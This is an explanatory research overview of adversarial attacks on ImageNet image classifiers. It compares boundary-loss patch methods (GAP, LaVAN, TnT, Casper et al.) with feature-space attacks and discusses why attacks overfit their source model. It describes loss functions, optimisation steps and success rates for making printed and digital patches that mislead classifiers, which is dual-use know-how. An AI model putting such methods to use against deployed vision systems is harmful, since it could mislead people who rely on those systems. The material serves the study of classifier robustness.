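# Decision-boundary and feature-space adversarial attacks: why attacks fitted to one model's boundary transfer poorly

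## What does it mean for an attack to overfit the model it was made on?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the picture, or to the scene in front of the camera, that makes the classifier choose wrongly. Some attacks transfer, meaning they also succeed on networks that the attacker did not use to make them. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), an early paper on the subject, reported that inputs made to mislead one model often mislead another that does the same task, even if it has a different architecture or training set. But many attacks succeed nearly every time on the network they were made on and hardly ever on a second one. A common explanation is that the attack has overfitted, a term from statistics, to the network it was made on.

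### Encoder, head and decision boundary

Most of this research uses networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled images. Such a network has two parts. The encoder, written f, is the long stack of layers that turns an image x into a feature vector f(x), a list of numbers that summarises the image. The head is a single linear layer. It holds one row of weights wₖ and one constant bₖ for each class k, and the rows together form a matrix W. Multiplying the features by the weights and adding the constant gives each class a raw score, called a logit:

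zₖ = wₖ · f(x) + bₖ

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

Pr(k | x) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model predicts the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log Pr(k | x) for the correct class k. This loss is close to zero when k has nearly all the probability.

A decision boundary is the surface on which the top two class scores are equal, so that crossing it changes the prediction. Between classes i and j it is the set of images for which

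(wᵢ − wⱼ) · f(x) + (bᵢ − bⱼ) = 0

In feature space, the space of the vectors f(x), the decision boundary is flat, and the head alone determines its position and tilt. In pixel space the boundary is curved and irregular because the encoder is nonlinear, and its shape also depends on the encoder's weights. Two networks can classify nearly every ordinary photograph the same way and still have quite different boundaries. The coordinates of their feature vectors don't correspond either, so the tenth number in one network's vector has no particular relation to the tenth number in the other's.

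### Architecture families

Encoders differ in design. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, using the same weights at every position, and stacks many such layers so that the later ones respond to larger patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into square tiles, turns each tile into a vector, and mixes the vectors by attention, a weighting that the network computes afresh for each image. (Papers on transformers call the tiles "patches", which have nothing to do with adversarial patches.)

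The main comparison of patch attacks across designs comes from Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Transport Based Adversarial Patch to Leverage Large Scale Attack Transferability*. They sorted 26 ImageNet networks into seven groups:

| Family | Networks | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Older convolutional networks | ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 (V1), four DenseNets, VGG19, Inception-v3 | 74.9% |
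| ResNets with newer training | ResNet-50 (V2), a self-supervised ResNet-50 | 77.6% |
| EfficientNet | B0 to B4 | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXt | Tiny, Small | 82.4% |
| DeiT | Tiny, Small, Base | 77.8% |
| Swin | Tiny, Small, Base | 82.4% |
| Adversarially trained | a ResNet-50, a DeiT-Small | 65.4% |

EfficientNet and ConvNeXt are more recent convolutional designs. DeiT and Swin are vision transformers, and Swin computes attention inside local windows that shift from layer to layer. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data so that the network learns to resist them. The groups are based on training recipe as well as architecture. The V1 and V2 versions of ResNet-50 have the same layers but are in different rows because they were trained differently, so a gap between two families is not always due to architecture.

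### Perturbations, patches and the patch operator

The classic attack adds an adversarial perturbation, a faint pattern spread over the whole image, and keeps its strength within a strict limit. For example, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a recent benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), allows no pixel to change by more than 16 of its 255 brightness levels. Adding this pattern requires access to the digital image itself, which an attacker outside the system seldom has.

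An adversarial patch can change pixels by any amount, but only within a limited area. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) printed one as a sticker and put it on a table next to a banana. VGG16 classified the scene as a banana with 97% confidence before the sticker was added, and as a toaster with 99% confidence afterwards. They made the sticker without reference to that table or banana because they wanted one patch that would work in any scene.

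To get there, the attacker needs a way of writing "this patch, in that picture, at that spot". Brown and colleagues defined a patch operator, A(p, x, t, l), which takes a patch p, applies a transformation t such as a rotation or a change of scale, and pastes the result into image x at location l. (They list the arguments in a slightly different order, and Labarbarie and colleagues write δ for the patch and e for the location.) The attacker then looks for the patch with the lowest average loss:

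p̂ = arg min over p of E[ L(A(p, x, t, l)) ]

E is the average over a set of training images and a range of transformations and locations. L is the loss the attacker chooses to compute on the source model. The attacker optimizes the patch by gradient descent, repeatedly computing how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel and adjusting the pixels accordingly.

In their 2024 experiments, Labarbarie and colleagues used modest transformations. They rotated the patch by up to ten degrees in the plane of the image and five degrees out of it, varied its size, brightness and blur, added noise, and kept it away from the centre so that it did not hide the object. They trained on 40,000 images and tested on 10,000 others. A patch that passes this test has generalised to new scenes, positions and viewing angles. However, the average does not include different networks.

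### Transfer and how to measure it

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights and gradients. Black-box attackers have less access, and Wang and colleagues divide their attacks into three types. A score-based attack queries the model and uses the scores it returns, a decision-based attack gets only the predicted label, and a transfer attack makes no queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises on a source model, which many papers call the "surrogate", and applies the result unchanged to a target model, or "victim". "Target" can also refer to a class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts the class the attacker chose, such as toaster, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

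Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer than untargeted ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, cites a 2017 study by Papernot and colleagues, which found that transferable untargeted examples are easy to find, while targeted examples rarely keep their target label on a new model. A plausible reason is that an untargeted attack can move the input in any direction that leads out of the correct class, whereas a targeted attack has to reach the same class in both models, which divide the space differently.

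Researchers usually measure a patch by its targeted success rate, the share of attacked images that a model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The baseline on ImageNet is about 0.1%, which is how often Labarbarie and colleagues found that unaltered images were classified as the target class. Pasting in a picture of a real object of that class raised the rate to 1.4% on average. A patch that reaches 5% on a network it wasn't made on therefore has some effect, but too little for an attacker to rely on.

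*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the fooling rate as the share of examples fooling the source model that also fool the target. Suppose an attack works on 10 images in 100 on the source model, and 5 of those 10 also fool the target. Its fooling rate is 50%, while its plain success rate on the target is 5%. The fooling rate isolates transfer, while the success rate also depends on the strength of the attack, so figures from papers that use different measures can't be compared directly.

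### Overfitting, applied to an attack

A model overfits when it does well on its training data but badly on new data from the same distribution. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to attacks in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*. Making an adversarial example is also an optimisation, in which the example's pixels correspond to the trained parameters, the source model to the training data, and other models to the test set. Transfer is generalisation in this analogy, so an attack has overfitted if it succeeds on its source model but fails on others.

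Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, had already used the word in this sense, and their results show why it seemed apt. They made untargeted perturbations on Inception-v3 and tested them on three other convolutional networks:

| Attack made on Inception-v3 | Inception-v3 (source) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 |
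|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 21.7% |
| Many small steps | 99.9% | 14.8% | 11.6% | 8.9% |
| Many small steps, image randomly resized and padded | 99.9% | 35.5% | 27.8% | 21.4% |

Attacking the source model with many steps instead of one raised the success rate there from about two thirds to nearly all, but lowered it on the other models. A model trained too long on too little data overfits in the same way. Developers randomly resize and crop training photographs to keep a network from memorising them, and when Xie and colleagues did something similar at each step of the attack, the success rate on other models more than doubled, with no loss on the source. The drop in transfer from one step to many may be partly due to the size of the change, because a single step moves every pixel by the full allowance and the iterated attack need not. The gain from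 random resizing is less affected by this problem, since the step size and the limit on each pixel stay the same.

Low transfer is evidence of overfitting only if the attack succeeds more often on its source model than on the target. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people judge adversarial images, includes two attacks, SemAdv and AdvPP, that transferred poorly from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They had also done poorly on that ResNet-50, so the paper attributes the result to weak attacks rather than to tuning for one model.

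A perfect success rate on the source model doesn't show that an attack has overfit, because an attack can fit its source almost perfectly and still work fairly well on other designs. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the targeted attack SU reaches 100% on ResNet-50, its source, but 0.9% on a standard vision transformer and 4.3% on Swin. Everywhere, another targeted attack, reaches 99.8% on the same source and still gets 23.0% and 54.7% on those two transformers. Wang and colleagues attribute SU's failure to overfitting on "source-specific features", which is not quite the same as overfitting on a decision boundary. SU's loss combines the cross-entropy for the target class with a term that compares hidden features, so its poor transfer could come from either kind of overfitting.

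The analogy is loose because a model normally learns from thousands of examples and is tested on others from the same pool, while a patch made on one network has a single training example and may be tested on networks of a different design. Brown and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training a single patch on four ImageNet networks and testing it on a fifth, which amounts to collecting more data. They also tried their patch on Demitasse, a third-party recognition app, and found some transfer, but only when the patch covered a significant fraction of the image.

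### The place of the change and the place of the loss

Any attack involves two independent choices that method names often don't distinguish. The attacker chooses what to change, which can be the pixels of the whole image, the pixels of a patch, or the latent code of a generator (the internal numbers from which an image-making network produces a picture). The attacker also chooses where to measure the result, either at the source model's class scores or at its hidden features.

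Here, a boundary attack is one whose loss is computed from the source model's class scores or probabilities, while a feature-space attack uses the model's hidden features. Both normally produce an altered image. The patch methods that recur in the comparison are GAP, LaVAN, TnT and a method by Casper and colleagues. According to Labarbarie and colleagues, TnT and the Casper method work through the latent representation of a generator, while GAP and LaVAN optimise a patch without one. All four are still boundary attacks, because they score the patch by the log of the softmax output for the target class.

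The Casper paper's title can be confusing because it uses the term "feature-level adversaries" for attacks that alter the features of a generator, not those of the classifier under attack. Wang and colleagues use "feature-level" for losses that compare the classifier's features on clean and attacked images, which is close to what "feature-space" means here. Their review also covers methods that interfere with a hidden layer while the attack is being built. One of these, Clean Feature Mixup, blends the features of ordinary images into those of the attacked image. This changes how the gradient reaches the pixels, but does not by itself determine where in the network the loss is computed.

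"GAP" is also ambiguous. In the 2024 comparison and in *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), it means the patch of Brown and colleagues. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2019), it means the kind of method described in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed and colleagues, 2018), which trains a generator to produce perturbations for whole images.

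The last confusing term is "decision-based". Chen and colleagues use it in its standard sense, for attacks that query a model and learn only its top label. One well-known attack of this type is called Boundary Attack. Labarbarie and colleagues, however, use "decision boundary-based" for patches optimised with full access to a source model's class scores.

### The claim

Labarbarie and colleagues found that existing patches performed poorly on newer model families, in some cases even when the source and target belonged to the same family. They concluded that such a patch "tends to overfit on the specific weights of the model". They say this of all their baselines, including a feature-space method, but particularly of GAP, LaVAN, TnT and the Casper method. They argue that a loss defined in feature space reduces the overfitting because the resulting patch depends more on information that different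 networks share.

The paper's appendix makes the narrower claim that boundary patches overfit the source model's classifier, meaning its linear head. This differs from overfitting the model as a whole, because the head is only one of many layers and a patch could be closely fitted to the encoder's weights while depending very little on the head.

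## How do GAP, LaVAN, TnT and the Casper et al. method work?

GAP was designed to make a sticker that would work in any scene, LaVAN to find blind spots in a single classifier, TnT to make a patch that people would take for an ordinary flower, and the Casper et al. method to learn what a classifier associates with each class. None of the four was designed mainly to study transfer between networks. The methods differ much more in how they make the patch than in how they score it.

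### GAP: one patch for any scene

In GAP, the attacker optimises the pixels of the patch directly. Brown and colleagues looked for the patch

p̂ = arg max over p of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, t, l)) ]

where ŷ is the target class. This is the general patch objective with the cross-entropy for the target class as its loss. The logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a scene in which the patch fails completely costs far more than one in which it falls a little short. That favours a patch that works tolerably well everywhere over one that works perfectly in half the scenes.

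The five ImageNet networks in their main experiment were Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They optimized one patch against all five and averaged its success over those five. They optimized another against a single network and tested it only on that network. For the transfer test, they optimized a patch against four of the networks and tested it on the fifth. As a control, they pasted in a photograph of a toaster. They repeated each test at a range of patch sizes, using 400 random images per size and a random position in each image.

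Brown and colleagues plot success against patch size, and the optimised patches did far better than the toaster photograph. They add that a patch must be fairly large to work on an unseen network, in any scene and for a chosen class. Attacks on a single known image need to change much less of it. Other researchers had already fooled a network on most of a set of 32 × 32 images by changing one pixel in each.

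A boundary patch can transfer, but the conditions here were favourable. The patch was trained on four networks instead of one, and all five, including the held-out one, were convolutional networks of the same period. VGG16 and VGG19 are very similar, so holding out one while training on the other would be a mild test. The sticker in the well-known banana demonstration was trained on all five networks, including VGG16, so that demonstration did not test transfer. More importantly, Brown and colleagues did not try the single-model patch on a second network, so their experiment can't show how much such a patch overfits its source. Training on several networks remains a standard way to improve transfer, and *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a dataset of ready-made patches for testing classifiers, uses it for that reason.

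Brown and colleagues also suggested that the patch works because it is more salient to the network than any real object. A photograph may contain several objects, but its ImageNet label names only one, so the network has to learn to pick out the most salient item. If this were the whole explanation, we would expect the patch to transfer well, because every ImageNet classifier learns from the same singly labelled photographs.

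### LaVAN: pushing the original class down

LaVAN, short for "localized and visible adversarial noise", also optimises pixels, but in a much smaller area. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, estimated that a GAP patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of white-box tests. They wanted to know whether 2% could be enough if the patch didn't have to survive printing. A mask m, equal to one inside a small square and zero elsewhere, determines which pixels the patch δ replaces:

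x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The attacker then maximises the difference between two logits:

z_target(x′) − z_original(x′)

The original class is the one the network predicted for the clean image. The first term raises the score of the attacker's class and the second lowers the score of the class the network would otherwise have chosen. Karmon and colleagues used the scores before the softmax because this decouples the classes from one another and speeds up convergence. (A later method, the logit loss, keeps only the first term.)

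Labarbarie and colleagues describe LaVAN a little differently, as GAP's objective plus a term that minimises the log softmax of the true class. If the two terms have equal weight and the network had classified the clean image correctly, the descriptions are equivalent. Writing S for the sum Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) in the softmax,

log Pr(target) − log Pr(original) = (z_target − log S) − (z_original − log S) = z_target − z_original

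The sum cancels, which removes the scores of the other 998 classes and leaves (w_target − w_original) · f(x′) + (b_target − b_original). This expression equals zero on the decision boundary between the two classes. LaVAN is therefore literally a boundary attack, since its objective measures which side of that boundary the image is on in the source model's feature space, and how far away it is.

All of LaVAN's experiments used one network, Inception-v3, and a patch of 42 × 42 pixels in an image of 299 × 299. Karmon and colleagues began with patches made for one image and one position. These reached the target class with at least 90% confidence in 79% of cases, but moving the patch by a single pixel was enough to bring back the original class. A patch can evidently overfit its position as well as its network, and the remedy was more variety in training. For the second set of patches, they drew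 a random position and one of 100 training images at every step. They made patches for 14 target classes and pasted them into the corner of 100 new images. One version could use pixel values outside the range of a real image, and the other could not:

| Result on 100 new images | Unrestricted pixel values | Valid pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| Target class predicted with at least 90% confidence | 43% | 28.3% |
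| Target class predicted | 89% | 74.1% |
| Original class no longer predicted | 100% | 78.9% |

Success varied widely with the target class. The patch for "baseball" gave that class an average score above 0.9 on most kinds of image, while the patch for "volcano" rarely raised its class's average above 0.3. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small patch can imitate a local texture more easily than the overall shape of a mountain. They tested only 14 classes, but the spread is large enough that two studies with different target classes could report very different success rates for the same method.

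Karmon and colleagues call the LaVAN patches "transferable", meaning that the patches work on new images and in new positions. They say that each patch is specific to the model it came from. They did not test the patches on a second network, and they left open whether other architectures would be vulnerable in different ways.

The LaVAN paper tests the idea that the patch is the most salient object in the scene. The test starts from a patched image that the network misclassifies, takes gradient steps over the whole image until the original class returns, and then checks where the changes are concentrated. The most heavily changed square overlapped the patch in less than 1% of cases by one measure and about 5% by another. The paper concludes that the network often does not identify the patch as the cause of its error. This is evidence against the salience explanation, but it is not decisive,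 because the easiest place to repair a prediction need not be the place where it went wrong.

### TnT: searching a generator for a flower

Both GAP and LaVAN patches tend to look like noise with pieces of the target class in it. An attacker can make a more ordinary-looking patch with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a short list of random numbers, the latent vector, into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell these images from real ones. After training, the generator turns most latent vectors into plausible images. The attacker can then search over latent vectors instead of pixels, and every candidate patch will look more or less like the things the generator learned to produce.

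Doan, Xue and colleagues, in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, did this with flowers. They trained a GAN on 945 flower pictures from Google Images and then left its weights alone. The search goes as follows:

1. Draw a random latent vector z of 128 numbers and let the generator produce a flower, G(z).
2. Remove the background and paste the flower into the lower right corner of a batch of images.
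3. Run the source model on these images and compute the loss.
4. Follow the gradient of the loss back through the classifier and the generator to z, and move each of its 128 numbers by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. When the flower fools the classifier on enough of the batch, check it on a validation set. If the search fails, start again from another z.

The loss is

ℓ(x′, target) − λ ℓ(x′, original)

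where ℓ is the cross-entropy and λ sets the weight of the second term. As in LaVAN, the second term drives the image away from its original class, and Doan and colleagues included it because it makes a targeted attack converge faster. With λ = 1, the softmax sums cancel again, and minimising this loss is the same as maximising LaVAN's objective. The two methods then differ only in where the patch comes from.

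The flowers covered 10% to 20% of the image. Using 100 images, Doan and colleagues found flowers that made VGG-16, Inception-v3 or WideResNet50 predict the chosen class on 94% to 95% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. One flower, which made WideResNet50 predict "conch", had a success rate between about 92% and 97% in nine positions. In a survey of 250 people, 90% voted that the flowers looked natural, against 12% for GAP patches and 0.4% for LaVAN patches.

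Natural-looking patches need to be larger. When Doan and colleagues let the generator's weights change during the attack, the patches stopped looking like flowers but worked while covering only 2% of the image. On LaVAN's 14 target classes and the same network, these smaller patches succeeded 98.1% of the time, compared with the 74.1% reported by Karmon and colleagues.

The transfer test was much smaller, with one patch per source model and 100 random images. Doan and colleagues made it untargeted because targeted transfer had proved difficult in earlier work.

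| Source model | Its accuracy on clean images | Success on itself | Success on the five others |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet50 | 78.5% | 97% | 63–78% |
| Inception-v3 | 77.5% | 91% | 46–80% |
| MnasNet | 73.5% | 87% | 47–74% |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 91% | 38–70% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 80% | 45–64% |
| SqueezeNet | 58.1% | 99% | 36–51% |

Doan and colleagues call the patches highly transferable and observe that those made on more accurate networks transfer better. But the success rates include mistakes the networks would have made without a patch. SqueezeNet, the easiest target for most of the patches, misclassifies about 42% of unpatched ImageNet images. In a separate control on 100 images, the error rate was 22% with no patch and about 25% with a randomly chosen flower. Patches from the other five networks succeeded on WideResNet50 36% to 47% of the time, so transfer accounts for perhaps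 10 to 20 percentage points. Because any wrong answer counted as success, the test can't show whether a flower that makes one network predict "conch" makes another predict "conch" too.

A generator may improve transfer because it greatly reduces the space the optimiser has to search. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (2021) reports that patches against face recognition transfer less well when that space is larger. Doan and colleagues did not compare how well their flower patches and ordinary pixel patches transfer, so their results neither support nor undermine this idea.

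*Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) distinguishes methods like TnT, which search an already trained generator, from those that train a GAN for the attack. PS-GAN, published by Liu and colleagues in 2019, is in the second group. It trains a generator to turn an existing patch into an adversarial one that suits its surroundings, and uses a model of visual attention to decide where to put it. According to Doan and colleagues, PS-GAN makes a different patch for each image and aims only to cause some wrong answer, so it is not a universal targeted attack like the other four. Liu and colleagues found some transfer to unseen models, but Labarbarie and colleagues point out that the experiments used a small dataset of traffic signs.

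### Casper et al.: patches for interpreting a network

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used a generator for a different purpose, to help people understand a network's faults. A conventional adversarial pattern shows that a network can fail, but it looks like noise, so people learn little from it about what the network has got wrong. A patch that contains something people can name, such as a set of coloured balls, suggests a specific fault that they can then check.

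Casper et al. used BigGAN, which can generate images of any ImageNet class. TnT adjusts the latent vector at its generator's input, whereas Casper et al. added a perturbation δ to the output of one of the generator's inner layers and let the remaining layers turn the result into an image. They used this perturbation in three main types of attack. In patch attacks, which generally worked best, they pasted a generated square into a photograph. In region attacks, they replaced part of the inner representation of a generated image, so that the change blended into the scene. In generalized patch attacks, they cut out the area that a region attack had changed most and pasted it elsewhere.

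The objective is to find the δ that minimises

E[ L_CE(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), ŷ) + L_reg(A(x, δ, t, l)) ]

C is the classifier under attack and L_CE is the cross-entropy for the target class ŷ, so the first part is GAP's objective with the sign reversed. The second part controls how the patch looks. In its full form it has four terms:

L_reg = λ₁ TV + λ₂ L_D + λ₃ H − λ₄ L_CE′

The total variation, TV, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. L_D is low when BigGAN's discriminator classifies the patch as a real picture. The last two terms come from an auxiliary classifier, which receives the patch alone, enlarged to fill the frame. H is the entropy of this classifier's output, and is low when the patch clearly resembles some class. L_CE′ is the classifier's cross-entropy for the target class. It has a minus sign, so the optimiser increases it to keep the patch from looking like the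 target. Casper and colleagues call the result a "disguised" attack. They used adversarially trained ResNet-50s as auxiliary classifiers, which made the patches easier to interpret. The last term could in principle make transfer harder, since it steers the patch away from anything a second network would classify as the target, though only when the patch fills the frame.

In their main experiment, Casper et al. attacked a ResNet-50 with patches covering one sixteenth of the image, and compared the full method with six versions that left out one or more components. For each version, they collected 250 patches that the ResNet-50 did not assign to the target class when the patch was shown alone. The version with every component removed, including the generator, was essentially GAP, and it was the least effective. Optimizing pixels directly can produce any patch that a generator can, so this result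 suggests that the generator makes good patches easier to find. But the selection may have put GAP at a disadvantage. Karmon et al. observed that GAP patches partly resemble their target class, and if the more powerful patches resemble it most, this experiment would have excluded them.

Casper and colleagues then made another 100 disguised patches, printed the 10 best and photographed each beside nine objects. The ResNet-50's mean confidence in the target class was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318, so some printed patches worked very well and others hardly at all. By comparison, pasting a resized photograph of the target class into digital images had given a mean confidence of 0.0024.

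The most important experiments for Casper et al.'s purpose were the "copy/paste" attacks. They made patches that caused the network to classify bees as flies, noticed coloured circles in the patches, and guessed that the network associated a bee plus coloured balls with a fly. They then pasted an ordinary picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The ResNet-50's classification changed from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97%. Similarly, adding a blue object to a picture of an Indian elephant could make the network classify it as an African elephant.

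The evidence is selective, because Casper et al. tried up to 10 natural pictures for most of the attacks and displayed the six most affected photographs out of 50. They describe it as a proof of concept. Still, it shows that at least part of a boundary patch's effect can come from something a person can see and name, rather than from a hidden pattern of pixels. The copy/paste tests used only the network that had suggested the association, so they don't show whether other networks make it too.

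In an appendix, Casper and colleagues tested transfer by optimising patches and generalized patches on seven networks at once: AlexNet, VGG19, Inception-v3, DenseNet-121, a vision transformer and two adversarially trained ResNet-50s. They then tried them on an ordinary ResNet-50. Many failed, but "a sizable fraction" reached a mean confidence above 0.1 in the target class, which is low for an attack but about 40 times the figure for a pasted photograph. The mix of source models was unusually broad for the time, but two of the seven had the same architecture as the target. Labarbarie and colleagues consider this evidence ambiguous because Casper and colleagues give no success rates for transfer.

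### What the four losses have in common

| Method | What the optimiser changes | What it reads from the source model | The authors' own transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | Pixels of the patch | Log-probability of the target class | Four networks to a fifth, targeted |
| LaVAN | Pixels of the patch | Target logit minus original logit | None |
| TnT | Latent vector of a flower generator | Log-probability of the target class, with a term against the original class | One network to five others, untargeted |
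| Casper et al. | Inner layer of BigGAN | Log-probability of the target class | Seven networks to an eighth, targeted |

None of the original papers reports a targeted attack made on one network and tested on another, as the 2024 comparison does. Their high success rates are white-box results, so they are little help in judging how closely the patches fit the networks they were made on.

GAP, LaVAN, TnT and the Casper et al. method are grouped together because the main loss in each depends only on the source model's logits. Two patches that produce the same logits therefore get the same main loss, even if one gives features typical of the target class and the other gives features unlike those of any real photograph. In TnT and the Casper et al. method, a generator restricts which patches are possible, but it isn't used to evaluate whether a patch works.

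The disguise terms of Casper and colleagues are a partial exception, because they use the outputs of a discriminator and a second classifier. But these terms govern how the patch looks on its own, and the push towards the target class comes only from the classifier under attack, so these "feature-level" attacks are still boundary attacks. Replacing the cross-entropy with a distance between the source model's hidden features would make the method a feature-space attack, though it could still use BigGAN and the patches might look much the same to a person.

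## How do attacks on internal representations work?

Let fₗ(x) be the output of layer l of the source model, and let f(x) be the output of the last layer before the head. In a feature-space attack, the attacker computes the loss from fₗ(x), so the layers after l, including the head, do not affect the result.

The attacker carries over only the image, and the target model computes its own features from it, in its own coordinates. A change to one network's features therefore matters to another only if the same pattern in the image has a similar effect in both. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, set out three assumptions behind this approach:

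- Moving the features far enough will change the predicted class, and small changes to the pixels can move them that far.
- The deep layers of different networks learn similar features when the networks learn from similar data. Nobody can read off exactly what a deep layer has learned, so Inkawhich and colleagues relied on earlier evidence that one network can reuse another's features.
- Different networks have similar decision boundaries, and the target class lies in a similar direction from the original image in each of them.

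A targeted attack succeeds only if the image falls on the intended side of the target model's decision boundary, whichever layer the attacker used to make it. This last assumption is easy to overlook because feature-space attacks are meant to avoid depending on a decision boundary.

### Disruption

The simplest option is to push the features away from the values they have on the clean image. Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, did only that. They trained a generator to turn an image x into a slightly altered image x̂, and trained it to make

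‖fₗ(x) − fₗ(x̂)‖²

as large as possible. This is the squared distance between the two sets of features, and no label or class score enters it. They used a middle layer because the textures that such layers detect looked similar across architectures, whereas later layers seemed too specific to one design and task.

Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, had earlier added a disruption term to an ordinary boundary attack. They looked for the altered image x̃ that maximises

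L_CE(x̃, y) + λ Σₗ ‖T(fₗ(x)) − T(fₗ(x̃))‖ + η Σᵢ |Rᵢ(x̃ − x)|

The first term is the cross-entropy for the correct class y, which an untargeted attacker wants to increase. The second sums the feature distances over many layers. T replaces the size of each activation with its square root and keeps its sign, so a few very large activations don't dominate the sum. In the third term, R averages the perturbation over small neighbourhoods of pixels. Fine noise averages out to almost nothing, so this term favours smooth patterns, which a network's convolutions are less likely to blur away.

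Zhou and colleagues justified the second term with an argument about gradients that has little to do with shared features. In a deep network, the gradient of the cross-entropy can become tiny by the time it reaches the pixels, whereas the gradient of a loss at a hidden layer passes back through fewer layers. Some of their results fit this explanation. VGG16 is relatively shallow and had much larger gradients, and perturbations made on it transferred about as well without the extra terms as with them. Perturbations made on Inception-v3 with the extra terms reduced Inception-v4's accuracy to 22.1%, compared with 67.7% for a plain iterated attack. However, the plain attack had already reduced Inception-v3's own accuracy to almost zero, so its gradients were strong enough to fool the source model. The smoothing term may also account for some of the gain.

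Features can move a long way without changing the predicted class, so an attacker may want to choose the direction as well as the distance. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, take the direction from an existing adversarial example. Suppose that x′ is such an example, made by any method. At layer l it displaces the features by

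Δ′ = fₗ(x′) − fₗ(x)

The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) starts again from the clean image and looks for a new image x″ whose displacement Δ″ maximises the dot product Δ″ · Δ′. This product is large when Δ″ is long and points the same way as Δ′. If Δ′ is (2, 1), for instance, a displacement of (4, 2) scores 10, while the slightly longer displacement (0, 5) scores only 5. A second version scores length and direction separately, with an adjustable weight α:

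α ‖Δ″‖ / ‖Δ′‖ + (Δ″ · Δ′) / (‖Δ″‖ ‖Δ′‖)

A longer perturbation in pixel space is more visible, but a longer displacement at a hidden layer need not be. The attacker can therefore accept a somewhat less accurate direction at the hidden layer to get a longer displacement, while staying within the same pixel limit.

ILA's loss contains no class scores, but the example that guides it usually comes from a boundary attack. Huang and colleagues compared 20 steps of a standard attack with 10 steps of the same attack followed by 10 of ILA. In one test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, they made the examples on ResNet-18 and tested them on DenseNet-121. DenseNet-121's accuracy was 35.1% under the standard attack and 30.4% under the version with ILA. Amplifying the direction found by the boundary attack helped, so that direction evidently carries some information that is useful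 against other networks.

Disrupting a network's features is enough for an untargeted attack, but it doesn't determine what they change to. A patch meant to make the network predict "bird house" in any scene needs a loss that specifies how the features should change.

### Matching one image

One possible destination is the features of a real picture of the target class. Inkawhich and colleagues call their 2019 method the Activation Attack. It takes a source image xₛ and a target image xₜ and minimises the distance

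J = ‖fₗ(xₜ) − fₗ(xₛ)‖

by altering the pixels of xₛ. In each of ten steps, the attacker computes the gradient of J, adds it to a running total from the earlier steps, and moves every pixel by a tenth of the allowed change in the direction that reduces J. The network's prediction never enters the calculation, unless the attacker chooses the final layer, where the "features" are the logits.

Inkawhich and colleagues chose target images from a library of random examples, with 100 per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 per class for ImageNet. For each source image, they picked a target class at random and used the example from that class whose features were furthest from the source's.

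Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021) object in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* that this procedure fails to separate what an image contains from where those contents are. A convolutional layer outputs a grid of feature vectors, one for each region of the image, and the distance J compares two grids position by position. If the source image has a cat on the left, the furthest picture of a dog is likely to have the dog on the right. The attack then has to move the object as well as change it, even though the object's position doesn't affect its class.

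Their solution is to ignore the positions and compare the two collections of vectors. One of their measures is the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = mean k(s, s′) + mean k(t, t′) − 2 · mean k(s, t)

Here s and s′ run over the vectors of the attacked image, t and t′ run over those of the target image, and the kernel k measures how similar two vectors are. Rearranging the grid doesn't change the result. With the simplest kernel, k(s, t) = s · t, the formula reduces to the squared distance between the average vectors of the two images. A polynomial kernel, (s · t + c)ᵈ, also accounts for how features vary together, and it gave the best targeted transfer of the versions Gao and colleagues tried. They also propose a loss that needs less computation. It matches the mean and variance of each channel, where a channel is one entry of the feature vector taken across all positions.

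Gao and colleagues describe this as matching distributions. Each distribution is over positions within a single image, so the attacker still has to choose which image to imitate.

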